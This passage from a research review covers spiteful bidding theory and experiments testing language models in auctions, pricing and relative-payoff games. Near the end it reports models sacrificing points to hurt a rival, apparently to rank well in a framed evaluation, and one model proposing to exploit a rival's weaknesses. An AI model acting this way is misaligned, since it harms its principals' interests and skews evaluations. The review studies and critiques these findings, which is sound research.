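Pursuing this goal lowers the agent's profit, but it can lower the rival's more. In the second-price auction with two bidders, each earns 0.167 on average if both maximise profit. If the agent switches to the formula above while the rival still bids its value, the agent's profit falls to 0.148 and the rival's to 0.074.

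### Selling several items at once

When several identical items are for sale, a spiteful bidder can hurt more than one rival with one bid. In *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, Vetsikas and Jennings (2007) worked out the equilibria for auctions of m items in which each bidder wants only one and every winner pays the same price. That price can be the lowest winning bid, as in a first-price auction, or the highest losing bid, as in a second-price auction.

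When the highest losing bid sets the price, the equilibrium bid is the same as in the ordinary second-price auction, regardless of the number of items, m. When the lowest winning bid sets the price, bidders bid below their values if the weight α is less than 1/(m − 1), exactly their values if it equals 1/(m − 1), and above their values if it is greater.

The threshold comes from the incentives of the lowest winning bidder. If it raises its bid by a cent, it pays a cent more, but so does each of the other m − 1 winners, which is worth α(m − 1) cents to a spiteful bidder. This gain equals its own extra payment when α(m − 1) = 1. With one item there are no other winners to hurt, so even a very spiteful bidder never bids above its value in a first-price auction.

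The table shows an example sale of three items to four bidders. The bids are for a bidder who values an item at 0.4, and the prices are averages per item.

| Spite weight α | Bid, lowest winning bid sets price | Average price | Bid, highest losing bid sets price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
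| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Above the threshold, which is 1/2 here, the seller does better when the price is the lowest winning bid. This reverses the ranking for a single item. Vetsikas and Jennings proposed, based on numerical calculations, that the reversal holds in general, and left the proof for later.

An agent that compares itself with the average rival never reaches the threshold. There are more bidders than items, so its weight of 1/(n − 1) is always below 1/(m − 1). It bids nv/(n + 1) whatever the number of items, the same as in the single-item auction. Only a more spiteful agent, such as one that subtracts its rivals' total profit, would bid above value under this rule.

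A spiteful bidder might also buy items it doesn't need, to keep them from rivals. Vetsikas and Jennings show that this doesn't help the bidder if its rivals are bidding at equilibrium, since a rival that loses an item also avoids paying for it, and the spiteful bidder has to pay instead. It can help if rivals bid too low, because taking an item then deprives a rival of a real profit and raises the price for the remaining winners.

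### Who comes out ahead?

Vetsikas and Jennings then calculated how agents with different spite weights would do against one another, with two items for sale and three to six bidders. Agents with a weight of 1/(n − 1) always earned more than their opponents. A single agent with a higher weight often beat opponents that all maximised profit, although its advantage shrank with more bidders or fewer items.

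When all the agents but one were highly spiteful, they pushed up prices for one another and earned much less than the less aggressive agent.

The paper concludes that trying to beat the competition is more effective than self-interest "in any competitive setting". That is true only if success means earning more than rivals. Profits fell for everybody as more aggressive agents took part, and an owner who wants money has no reason to accept lower profits just because rivals lose more.

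In a contest, though, success is relative. Vetsikas and Jennings cite the Trading Agent Competition, in which research teams enter programs that trade against one another. They report that entrants bid high for scarce goods they needed to make a profit. In earlier work with Selman, they had suggested that competition was the main reason the most successful strategies bid more than self-interest would predict. They accept that part of the bidding reflected what the goods were worth to the agents. Because they don't separate the two causes, the contest plausibly illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

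### Rewarding rank

A contest may reward agents only for how they rank. For example, an agent might score 1 if it ends a two-bidder auction with more surplus than its rival and 0 otherwise.

In a first-price auction, an agent rewarded for beating its rivals should bid just under its value, because any win below value puts it ahead and the size of the surplus doesn't matter. For example, against a rival who bids half its own value, an agent with a value of 0.4 finishes ahead 80% of the time by bidding 0.399, compared with 40% for the profit-maximising bid of 0.2. The higher bid reduces its average surplus from 0.08 to less than 0.001. If both bidders follow this strategy, the seller collects almost all of the winner's value.

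In a second-price auction against a truthful rival, every bid at or above a bidder's value gives it the same chance of earning more than the rival. Suppose our bidder's value is 0.4 and the rival's is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the rival's value is below 0.4, our bidder wins at a profit and finishes ahead. If the rival's value is higher, our bidder finishes behind whatever it bids, since it either loses to a rival that makes a profit or wins at a loss. Bids of 0.4 and 1 both put it ahead in 40% of auctions, but a bid of 0.4 earns 0.08 on average and a bid of 1 loses 0.1. An agent that learns only from its rank would have no reason to stop bidding 1.

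The theory is clearer when the rival overbids, because our bidder can then finish ahead by losing the auction. Suppose the rival bids halfway between its value and 1, so it never bids below 0.5. Our bidder can bid just under 0.5 and be sure to lose. The rival then pays almost 0.5 and loses money whenever its value is below that price, so our bidder finishes ahead about half the time. A bid of 0.4 would put our bidder ahead only 40% of the time.

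A lead from earlier auctions also changes the best bid. Suppose our bidder is 0.3 ahead with one second-price auction left, and its value is again 0.4. If it bids 0.4, a rival with a value above 0.7 can overtake it. If it bids 0.7, it cannot fall behind, because it loses at most 0.3 if it wins, and a rival that outbids it pays 0.7 and so gains at most 0.3. An observer who saw only this auction might think the bidder bid above its value out of spite.

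### Why relative payoff works against collusion

Two firms that each maximise their own profit minus the other's have nothing to gain by colluding. If one is ahead by 100 euros, the other is behind by 100, so their scores always add up to zero. The same is true of more than two firms if each compares its profit with the average of the others. A higher price may increase all their profits, but it can't improve all their scores.

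In *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, Lundgren (2006) patented a pay scheme for managers based on this argument. He noted that two of three firms can still collude against the third, because their combined score is their average profit minus the third firm's. In his analysis, they have a reason to do so only when the firms' costs differ. The scheme also rewards managers for sabotaging rivals, which he expected legal penalties to deter. But in a second-price auction, a bidder can legally raise a rival's costs by overbidding.

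Economists often study the effect on prices in a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, each earns 90 − q₁ − q₂ per unit. The first firm's profit minus the second's is then

(90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²).

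The first firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest at q₁ = 45. A difference maximiser should therefore produce 45 units whatever its rival does. A profit maximiser should produce half of 90 − q₂, so its best output depends on the rival's.

| Goals of the two firms | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 each |
| Both maximise own profit | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 each |
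| One maximises the difference, the other its own profit | 45 and 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 |
| Both maximise the difference | 45 and 45 | 10 | 0 each |

When both firms maximise the difference between their own profit and their rival's, the price falls to cost, as it would under perfect competition. If customers see the firms' products as different, Lundgren expected prices to stay above cost but below what profit maximisers would charge.

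A single difference maximiser earns more here than it would by maximising profit, because the other firm responds to its high output by producing less. That doesn't happen in a second-price auction, where a profit-maximising rival keeps bidding its value.

Firms that care only partly about relative profit can still collude. In *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, Guigou and de Lamirande (2015) assume that each manager maximizes their own firm's profit minus the rival's profit times a weight below 1, and that cheating ends collusion for good. If both weights are zero, collusion holds when each manager values a euro in the next round at 0.53 euros or more today. This threshold rises to 0.61 if both weights are 0.5, but to 0.58 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, so uneven incentives make collusion easier than even ones with the same average. They cite research finding that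 34% of 494 large American companies tied managers' pay to relative performance.

### Imitation and survival

Firms can end up behaving as if they wanted to beat their rivals even when nobody gives them that goal. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) challenged the idea, associated with Milton Friedman, that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximise profit. A firm with market power can act in a way that lowers its own profit but lowers its rivals' profits more, which makes it more likely than them to survive.

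In the Cournot example, suppose the two firms each produce 30 units and earn 900. If one raises its output to 45 and the other doesn't react, the price falls to 25. The first firm's profit drops to 675, but its rival's drops to 450. If the less profitable firm goes bankrupt, the spiteful firm survives.

In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that imitation can have the same effect. In his model, firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous round and occasionally make mistakes. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) explains why they end up at the competitive output, which is 45 here. Rivals copy a firm that moves to 45 because it earns more than they do, but they don't copy one that moves away because it earns less. If both firms produce 45 and one cuts back to 30, its profit rises from 0 to 450. But the other firm now earns 675, so the first firm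 copies it and returns to 45.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) prove in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that this result no longer holds if firms' costs differ even slightly, because the firms then spend some of their time at every output level they might share. But when the researchers ran the market with people, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor of what happened.

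Ding and colleagues raise another difficulty, that firms may stop imitating. In their model, firms can switch to best response, choosing the most profitable output given what the others last produced. They tend to adopt whichever rule has earned more on average. If two imitators have long produced 45 units each and earned nothing, and one tries best response, it cuts its output to 22.5 and earns 506. The remaining imitator earns 1,012 in that round, but its average includes the earlier rounds at zero, so best response may look like the better rule.

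If firms make mistakes less often when choosing rules than when choosing outputs, two outcomes can last in the long run. Either everyone imitates and produces 45, or everyone best-responds and produces 30. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a range of other outputs becomes possible. With more than two firms, that range can include the collusive output.

So for bidding software, the selection process matters as well as the stated goal. A developer who runs several programs against one another and keeps copying the top earner may end up with spiteful behaviour, even if each program is rewarded for its own profit.

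### Telling the objectives apart

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can learn a lot from how its overbidding varies, but usually needs to see it bid in more than one auction format. In a second-price auction, an agent that maximises the gap between its profit and its rivals' overbids most at low values, and so does one that buys as many wins as its budget allows. An observer can tell them apart in first-price auctions, where the first agent overbids more as value rises and the second still makes the same bid for everything.

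Clock auctions help distinguish spite from a win bonus. While three or more bidders remain, a spiteful bidder quits when the price reaches its value, but a bidder with a win bonus stays in until the price reaches its value plus the bonus (v + w).

Varying the kind of opponent is less informative. In a second version of their test with computer opponents, Morgan and colleagues propose matching people either with a computer that bids half its value or with passive participants who must bid half their values but keep their winnings. (They write that spite predicts lower bids against the passive people, but this looks like a slip because the first version predicts the opposite.) A program trained on the gap between its own profit and its opponent's should bid the same against both, because its reward counts the opponent's profit in either case.

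The table's forecasts apply to agents that have fully learned their goal. An agent that is still learning, or has misunderstood the rules, could show almost any of these patterns for a while.

| Goal | Second-price auction | First-price auction | Clock auction, three or more bidders left | More bidders in a second-price auction | Person or program as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit plus a bonus per win | Overbids by the same amount at every value | Overbids by the same amount at every value | Stays in past its value | No change | No effect |
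| Most wins within a budget | Same bid at every value | Same bid at every value | Quits at the same price at every value | May bid more or less, depending on the budget | No effect |
| Most value within a budget | Bids a fixed multiple of value | Bids as if all values were higher or lower by the same percentage | Quits at a fixed multiple of value | May bid more or less, depending on the budget | No effect |
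| Own profit minus rivals' average | Overbids most at low values, not at all at the top | Overbids most at high values | Quits at its value | Overbids less | People should overbid less against a program; a trained program should not |
| Rank, two bidders | Any bid at or above value, if the rival is truthful | Bids just under value | Does not apply | Does not apply | Only the opponent's bids matter |

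## Do language models bid too much?

In first-price auctions, most of the language models that researchers have tested bid too much. In second-price auctions, where people tend to overbid, most of the same models bid too little. More recent models come very close to the right bid in both, at least when they are told what the item is worth to them.

One of the first tests was AucArena, a 2023 game in which language models with a fixed budget competed in a series of ascending auctions. GPT-4 could manage its budget and keep to a stated goal, but simpler methods sometimes beat it. There is no simple formula for the best bid in a game like this, so it is hard to tell whether any particular bid was too high. Later experiments mostly use standard auction formats, for which the best bid can be worked out from theory.

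### Five models in seven auctions

The broadest comparison comes from Shah and colleagues, who updated their study in September 2026. They tested three large models that answer without reasoning at length first (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), a reasoning model that does (GPT-5-mini), and a small open model (Llama-3-8B).

Three copies of the same model bid in each main auction. Each copy wrote a short plan and then a bid, without results from earlier auctions. In a separate test, GPT-4o received past results over 15 rounds, but its bids did not improve.

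The seven formats were:

- first-price and second-price auctions with independent private values between $0 and $49
- a second-price auction and two clock auctions with private values that tend to be high or low together
- first-price and second-price auctions with a common value

In one clock auction the bidders could see when others quit, and in the other they couldn't.

To compare formats, Shah and colleagues divided the average gap between the actual and theoretical bids by the average theoretical bid. If the theoretical bid averages $20 and bids miss it by $2 on average, the error is 10%. Since this measure treats overbidding and underbidding alike, they also counted how many bids were above the theoretical bid and how many were below, ignoring any within 2% of it.

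Published experiments usually report summary figures rather than individual bids, so the researchers simulated human bids to match those figures. They did not run auctions with people. For each experiment, they assumed that some people bid close to equilibrium, some above it and some below it, in the proportions the original paper reported. They then repeated this 2,000 times with slightly different assumptions to see how much the results changed.

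In four experiments with human bidders, between 40% and 67% of second-price bids were above value. The highest figure comes from Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiment, where 27% of bids equalled the bidder's value and 6% were below it, so about 92% of the bids that differed from value were too high. In two of the other experiments, the average bid was 8% to 10% above value. Overbidding was much less common in clock auctions, at between 12% and 18%.

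The table combines the study's figures for independent private values. The shares are of all bids, including the correct ones.

| Bidder | Second-price: average error | Second-price: bids above value | First-price: average error | First-price: bids above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 5.6% | 67% | 24.8% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 13% | 27.6% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 49% | 24.1% | 97% |
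| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 0% | 27.1% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 6% | 38.2% | 18% |

In the second-price auction, 81% of GPT-4o's incorrect bids were too low. Gemini never bid noticeably above value, and about three quarters of its bids were correct. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid when it erred, as people do, but it mostly underbid when bidders' values tended to move together. GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium in both formats.

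The human first-price figure comes from groups of five bidders, where the equilibrium bid is 80% of value. Overbidding by 25% would therefore mean bidding the full value and making no profit, and it is doubtful that people really did this. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of value, so a language model that overbids by 25% still keeps a margin of about a sixth of the value. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that no simple model can match all of Kagel and Levin's published statistics at once, and they advise against comparing the sizes of human and model errors.

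Shah and colleagues put more weight on which formats are hard. Among the five private-value formats, the same format is harder for GPT-4o and for people in eight of the ten pairs. All three large non-reasoning models do worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. Llama's ranking is the reverse of the human one. Shah and colleagues suggest using models to screen auction designs cheaply before testing the best ones on people.

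Models also vary less than people do. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o and two Claude Sonnet models act as sellers in second-price auctions and set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' reserve prices averaged between 16 and 23, compared with 27 for people, whose prices were at least twice as spread out. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine published management experiments, two of them about auctions, with older models. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but not the range of human responses. If many bidders in a market use the same model, they may therefore all make the same mistake at once.

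### The habit behind the errors

The models' written plans suggest why they overbid in one format and underbid in the other. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) analysed about 14,000 plans for second-price auctions from the same three large non-reasoning models and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The average value was about $24.50, and on average Claude bid $0.50 below value, Gemini $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma $5.30.

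The most common plan was to bid a little below value to leave a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction but gains nothing in a second-price auction, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. It was the main idea in 63% of Gemini's plans and in more than a third of GPT-4o's and Claude's. With a value of $34, for example, GPT-4o planned to "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win", and bid $33.90.

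Gemma's most common plan, and GPT-4o's second most common, was to bid low to avoid overpaying. Claude planned to bid aggressively in 30% of cases, which fits its higher rate of overbidding. GPT-4o occasionally did the same, as when it bid $14.50 with a value of $14 to improve its chances of winning. In other plans, the models tried to guess what rivals would bid, or started from a convenient number such as half of their value.

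The worst bids came from plans that weren't tied to the bidder's value. Those bids averaged $4.84 below value, compared with $1.84 below for plans that deliberately left a margin. Gemma wrote more than half of the plans that weren't tied to value, usually describing itself as cautious or conservative.

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o bid in first-price and third-price auctions. It bid a similar share of its value in all three formats, although the right share differs greatly between them. The table applies those shares to our bidder, whose value is 0.4.

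| Format, with three bidders | Equilibrium bid | GPT-4o's average share of value | Bid implied for our bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.27 | 82% | 0.33 |
| Second-price | 0.40 | 88% | 0.35 |
| Third-price | 0.80 | 88% | 0.35 |

GPT-4o follows much the same rule in all three auctions, overbidding in the first-price auction and underbidding in the other two. The rule costs it more in the first-price auction. If both rivals bid at equilibrium, our bidder loses about 18% of its average surplus by offering 0.33 instead of 0.27. In the second-price auction, it loses only about 4% by bidding 88% of its value.

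In a first-price auction, even the fear of overpaying can lead to overbidding, because a bid just under value feels safe.

The plans predict the bids well, since the model almost always bid close to the dollar amount when a plan named one. They are less reliable as explanations, because a plan may not describe how the model arrived at the number. Zhu and colleagues also scored the plans mainly by searching for key phrases, and a second language model agreed with their broad categories only 64% of the time. GPT-4o's similar bids in all three formats are better evidence for the habit, because they don't depend on interpreting the plans.

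### Which explanations and formats help

Clock auctions reduce the errors. A bidder in a clock auction only has to decide, at each price, whether to stay or leave, so it doesn't have to work out how a sealed bid affects its chance of winning and the price. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o's average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50 and Gemma's from $5.30 to $0.30. Gemini's fell less, from $1.60 to $1.20. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% in a sealed second-price auction to less than 1% in the two clock auctions.

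GPT-5-mini couldn't be compared, because it announced the right strategy at the start and then never completed the step-by-step procedure.

If the auction has to stay sealed, explaining the rules better can help. Zhu and colleagues added short passages to the instructions and measured how far bids were above or below value.

| Addition to the instructions | Average error without it | Average error with it |
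|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens on winning and on losing, and says that the bid doesn't set the price paid | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Says only that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Says that all bidders are rational and all know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
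| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two passages that appeared to help most state a fact about the rules. Asking the model to think harder about rivals made its bids worse, because this encouraged it to base them on guesses about what rivals would do. The evidence is modest, since the two improvements are statistically significant when tested alone but narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold after correcting for testing 20 changes at once.

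Changes in the models' bids didn't match changes in their written plans. After reading that their bid decided whether they won but not what they paid, the models bid closer to value, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. Asking the models for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43%, but hardly improved the average bid.

In theory, attitudes to risk shouldn't affect bids in a private-value second-price auction. But the models bid lower when told to avoid risk, and Claude bid an average of $8.40 above value when told to seek it. A developer who adds a personality to a bidding agent may therefore change its bids for no good reason.

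Describing a sealed auction as if it were a clock auction has mixed results. Shah and colleagues told models to think of their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2%, and Gemma's from 26.3% to 13.5%. Gemini had been the most accurate, but its error rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's error fell slightly, but it switched from bidding a little too high on average to a little too low, and the share of its bids close to its value fell from 28% to 7%.

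### How newer models do

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and early 2025, so most of these results come from models that are now several generations old. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions. These newer models had an average error of just 3 cents. Many of their plans included a proof that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, which the older models' plans almost never did.

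The newer models can still fail if the rules are worded unusually. One version described the highest rival bid as a "price to win", which the bidder would pay if its own bid was higher. This is still a second-price auction, but Claude Sonnet 5 often took it for a first-price one. It then correctly derived the first-price equilibrium and bid about two thirds of its value. Its average error rose from zero to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

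Reasoning doesn't remove overbidding in every setting either. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested six small open reasoning models, including several versions of Qwen3. Each model saw a list of possible bids, with an estimated chance of winning for each, and had to choose the one with the highest expected profit. A model can do this by multiplying each bid's profit from winning by its chance of winning and picking the largest result, without guessing what rivals will do.

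When the models chose wrongly, they tended to pick the highest bid on the menu. In the scenarios based on eBay prices, with a fixed amount of reasoning, they lost between 7% and 17% of the available surplus to mistakes when winners paid their own bids. For the Qwen models and one DeepSeek model, picking the highest bid caused more than half of that loss. Sometimes a model wrote down figures that ranked the best option first, then chose another. This looks more like a failure to act on a calculation than a preference for winning, though the choices alone can't rule out such a preference.

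Researchers have mostly tested the larger models released in 2026 in more complicated markets. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested eleven leading models as merchants competing for 24 customers against three rule-based programs. The merchants had to choose both what to offer and how much to charge, and customers' preferences changed during the game. For a seller, the equivalent of overbidding is winning a customer by charging too little.

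Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most, $2,976 when allowed to reason at length, and GPT-5.4 earned the least, $266 with its reasoning turned off. Total profit correlated more strongly with profit per sale (0.99) than with the share of customers won (0.88), so the weaker models fell behind mainly on price. The benchmark has no equilibrium price for comparison, so it can't show whether even the best model charged the right amount.

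### Are the models spiteful?

When told to maximise profit, most of these models don't bid as spiteful agents would. A spiteful bidder overbids in both first-price and second-price auctions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash overbid only in first-price auctions, and GPT-5-mini overbids in neither.

GPT-4o's first-price bids can be misleading on their own, because spite and risk aversion can each explain them but neither predicts its second-price bids. Fitting the spite model to its average first-price bid of 82% of value gives a spite weight α of about 1.3, meaning that it would give up more than a dollar to cost a rival a dollar. With that weight, our bidder should offer 0.62 in the second-price auction, but GPT-4o's usual bidding pattern gives 0.35. Risk aversion predicts a bid of exactly 0.4, which is also too high.

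The profit-margin habit explains why these models bid low in second-price auctions and high in first-price auctions, even if they don't care how rivals fare. Generosity or tacit collusion could explain the low second-price bids, which reduce the price rivals pay, but a bidder trying to help its rivals would also bid low in first-price auctions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the hardest case, because about half its second-price bids were above value. In its plans, it wrote about winning, not about making rivals pay more, so a desire to win fits better than spite. Neither motive looks strong. In the runs that Shah and colleagues used to test the clock description, Claude's bids averaged about 2% above the average value. If spite alone had caused that, α would be only about 0.02. In the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Claude bid slightly below value on average, and a real preference ought to be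 more stable across the two studies.

These results don't rule out that language models can be spiteful. The models were told to care about profit, and they had no history with their rivals and no reason to resent them.

### When the value is uncertain

Common-value auctions remain difficult even for a model that bids almost perfectly with private values. In the version Shah and colleagues used, the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder received a signal that could be up to $20 too high or too low.

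All five models had larger errors in the first-price version than in the second-price one, as people do. Even GPT-5-mini, which did best, had errors of 30% in the first-price auction and 15% in the second-price auction, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o. The researchers calculate these errors differently from the private-value ones, so the percentages aren't comparable. Most of the figures come from only about 30 auctions per model.

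The researchers also varied the number of GPT-4o bidders. More bidders make the winner's curse worse, because the highest of seven signals is likely to be further above the item's true value than the highest of four.

| Number of bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made money | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
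| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

With seven bidders in the first-price auction, the average winner lost more than a fifth of what the item was worth. People also lose more in larger groups. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, the average loss was $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. The stakes and signals differed between the human and language-model auctions, so the dollar amounts are weak evidence of who bids better.

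*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* studied ChatGPT and DeepSeek against simulated opponents, some meant to represent people and others programmed to bid at equilibrium. The language models reduced their bids to allow for overestimates, but not by enough when their signals were high, and they suffered the winner's curse. When their signals were low, they didn't allow enough for the chance that they had underestimated the item's value.

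Seeing the results of earlier auctions made the winner's curse less severe. GPT-4o didn't improve with feedback in the private-value auctions run by Shah and colleagues, perhaps because its mistakes there were less obvious. Bidding too low in a second-price auction only occasionally means missing a small profit, whereas a bidder who falls for the winner's curse can see that it is losing money.

The study also found that equilibrium bidding may no longer be the best response to language models that bid aggressively. In a common-value auction, for example, a careful bidder may have to let an overconfident rival win at a loss.

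### Bidding with a limited budget

In a longer game, a model can also bid money it doesn't have. In *CATTLE TRADE*, Müller and Müller (2026) adapted a card game in which four players buy and trade animals to collect sets of four. They ran 242 games with seven cheaper language models and three simple rule-based programs, and instructed the models to maximise their expected score.

Here an "overbid" is a bid larger than the player's cash, not a bid above equilibrium. As a penalty, everyone sees how much money the player has, and the auction restarts with that player limited to what it can afford.

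| Player | Auctions with a bid above its cash | Points earned per coin spent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 1.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35% | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.47% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.49% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.20% | 0.23 |
| Best rule-based program | 0% | 1.55 |

The model that overbid most finished last, and the one that never overbid finished first. But overbidding happened in only about one auction in a hundred, so it can't account for much of the difference in scores. The prices players paid for cards probably mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent 1,193 coins for each set it completed, while the top players spent between 600 and 750. It bid as heavily at the start of the game as at the end, then ran short of cash. In one game it opened a trade with no money, so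 its opponent could beat the offer with the smallest coin.

Bidding low did not guarantee success. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the lowest bids relative to the value of the sets but finished second from last. Gemini 3 Flash started with small bids and raised them about tenfold by the end, when a single card could complete a set and multiply its score. It once paid far more than a card's face value and still gained about 1,800 points.

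Some models also raised their own bids when nobody had bid against them. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds as the only bidder. Müller and Müller can't say whether it mistook its own bid for a rival's or was just bidding to get the card. The rule-based programs also often raised their own bids, because an auction ended only when every bidder passed in the same round.

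The researchers allowed the models only a little reasoning and short answers, so the results may understate what the same models could do. Still, two of the three rule-based programs beat most of the language models, and none of the three ever bid more than it had. A developer can add a one-line check on the remaining budget to a language-model bidder without having to make the model better at strategy.

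## Do language models give up profit to get ahead of rivals?

Some language models give up points to stay ahead of another model when the instructions describe an evaluation. In bargaining games, most seem to put little weight on how much the other side gets, and several give away more than half of the money. Most auction experiments tell the models to maximise profit, but other experiments let them choose more directly between earning more and leaving a rival with less.

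### Points or a lead

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave eight models a choice of four options, each of which awarded points to the model and to a rival model. After each model chose, the researchers told it that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it switch. They then revealed the rival's choice and let the model switch again. There was no real rival, so the researchers made up its moves.

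The table shows the three versions of the game, with the model's own points first. The last two columns give the spite weight α at which a model would start to prefer the more hostile options.

| Version | A | B | C | D | α needed to prefer B to A | α needed to go beyond B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant gap" | 5, 7 | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | −3, −5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "Increasing gap" | 5, 7 | 4, 1 | 2, −2 | −1, −6 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
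| "Decreasing gap" | 5, 9 | 4, 1 | 1, −2 | −3, −4 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

A model that maximizes only its own points picks A. Moving to B lowers its score by one point and the rival's by between five and eight, so even a slight preference for hurting the rival is enough to favor B. Under C and D, the model gives up many more points to hurt the rival.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout the first two versions. Mistral Small also reliably chose B in the first, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched options as the rival's moves changed. Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme, moving to options that lost it points and heavily penalised the rival. Grok 3 mini mostly pursued its own points.

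Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Mistral as cooperative and Claude and DeepSeek as ethical but rigid, partly because the models justified B as fair or as good for both sides. But A gives both sides more. In the first version, a model that picks B gets one point less than it would under A, and the other side gets five less. GPT-5 mini explained more directly that it rejected A because its rival would gain more than it would.

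The scoring is also confusing because the "self-first" score rises when a model gives up its own points, so a model that always takes the most for itself scores zero. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that models did most to reduce the rival's points in the third version, and that their focus on the gap dipped in the second version and then recovered. A model that chose B every time would produce both patterns, scoring 0.42, 0.46 and 0.62 across the three versions for reducing the rival's points, and 1, 0.8 and 1 for the gap.

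Some of the most hostile choices look like mistakes. After an aggressive move by the rival, Qwen3-30B switched from A to C and gave up four points. B would have given it the same two-point lead as C and three more points. In the third version, a DeepSeek model matched the rival's choice of D and ended up with −3 points and a lead of one. B would have given it 4 points and a lead of three. In its explanation, the model wrongly placed the rival ahead, as though the rival's −4 were more than its own −3. Both models had just seen the rival's move, so they may also have been retaliating.

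### Is it envy?

Economists usually define envy as a dislike of having less than somebody else. The standard formula, which *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) sets out, takes a person's own payoff and subtracts both an envy weight times any shortfall against the other person and a guilt weight times any lead. In the first version of the game, A leaves the model two points behind, so a model with no guilt and an envy weight above one half would choose B. Envy can't explain choosing C or D, because B already puts the model ahead.

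A choice of B fits envy and mild spite equally well, but it also fits a model that is trying to do well on a test. The instructions present the game as a 100-point evaluation, and the model learns in the second turn whether it is leading or lagging, so it could reasonably conclude that its rank matters. When Claude explained why it chose B, it called a small lead reasonable "in a competitive evaluation".

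The second part of the study used four psychological questionnaires, reworded so that models compared themselves with other models. One item had models rate how strongly they agreed that they feel eaten up inside when Claude Haiku comes across better to users. Average ratings on that questionnaire ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7, with GPT-5 mini the highest. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that a lesser model might surpass it, and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit.

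These answers are poor evidence of envy. The items describe strong feelings and ask for a short reflection, which encourages the model to write in character. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have. The answers also vary with the setting. Gemini gave very hostile answers here, but its answers were the most modest of the eight models' when it compared itself with an imaginary sibling.

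Ramamoorthy and colleagues also checked whether each item in the workplace questionnaire was tied to the same underlying attitude in models as in people. If so, the correlation should be positive, but it averaged −0.80 for items about treating a rival's success as a challenge and −0.31 for items about treating it as a threat. They conclude that models fail to turn envy into self-improvement. It seems at least as likely that the questionnaire doesn't measure envy in language models at all.

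### Generous offers and low demands

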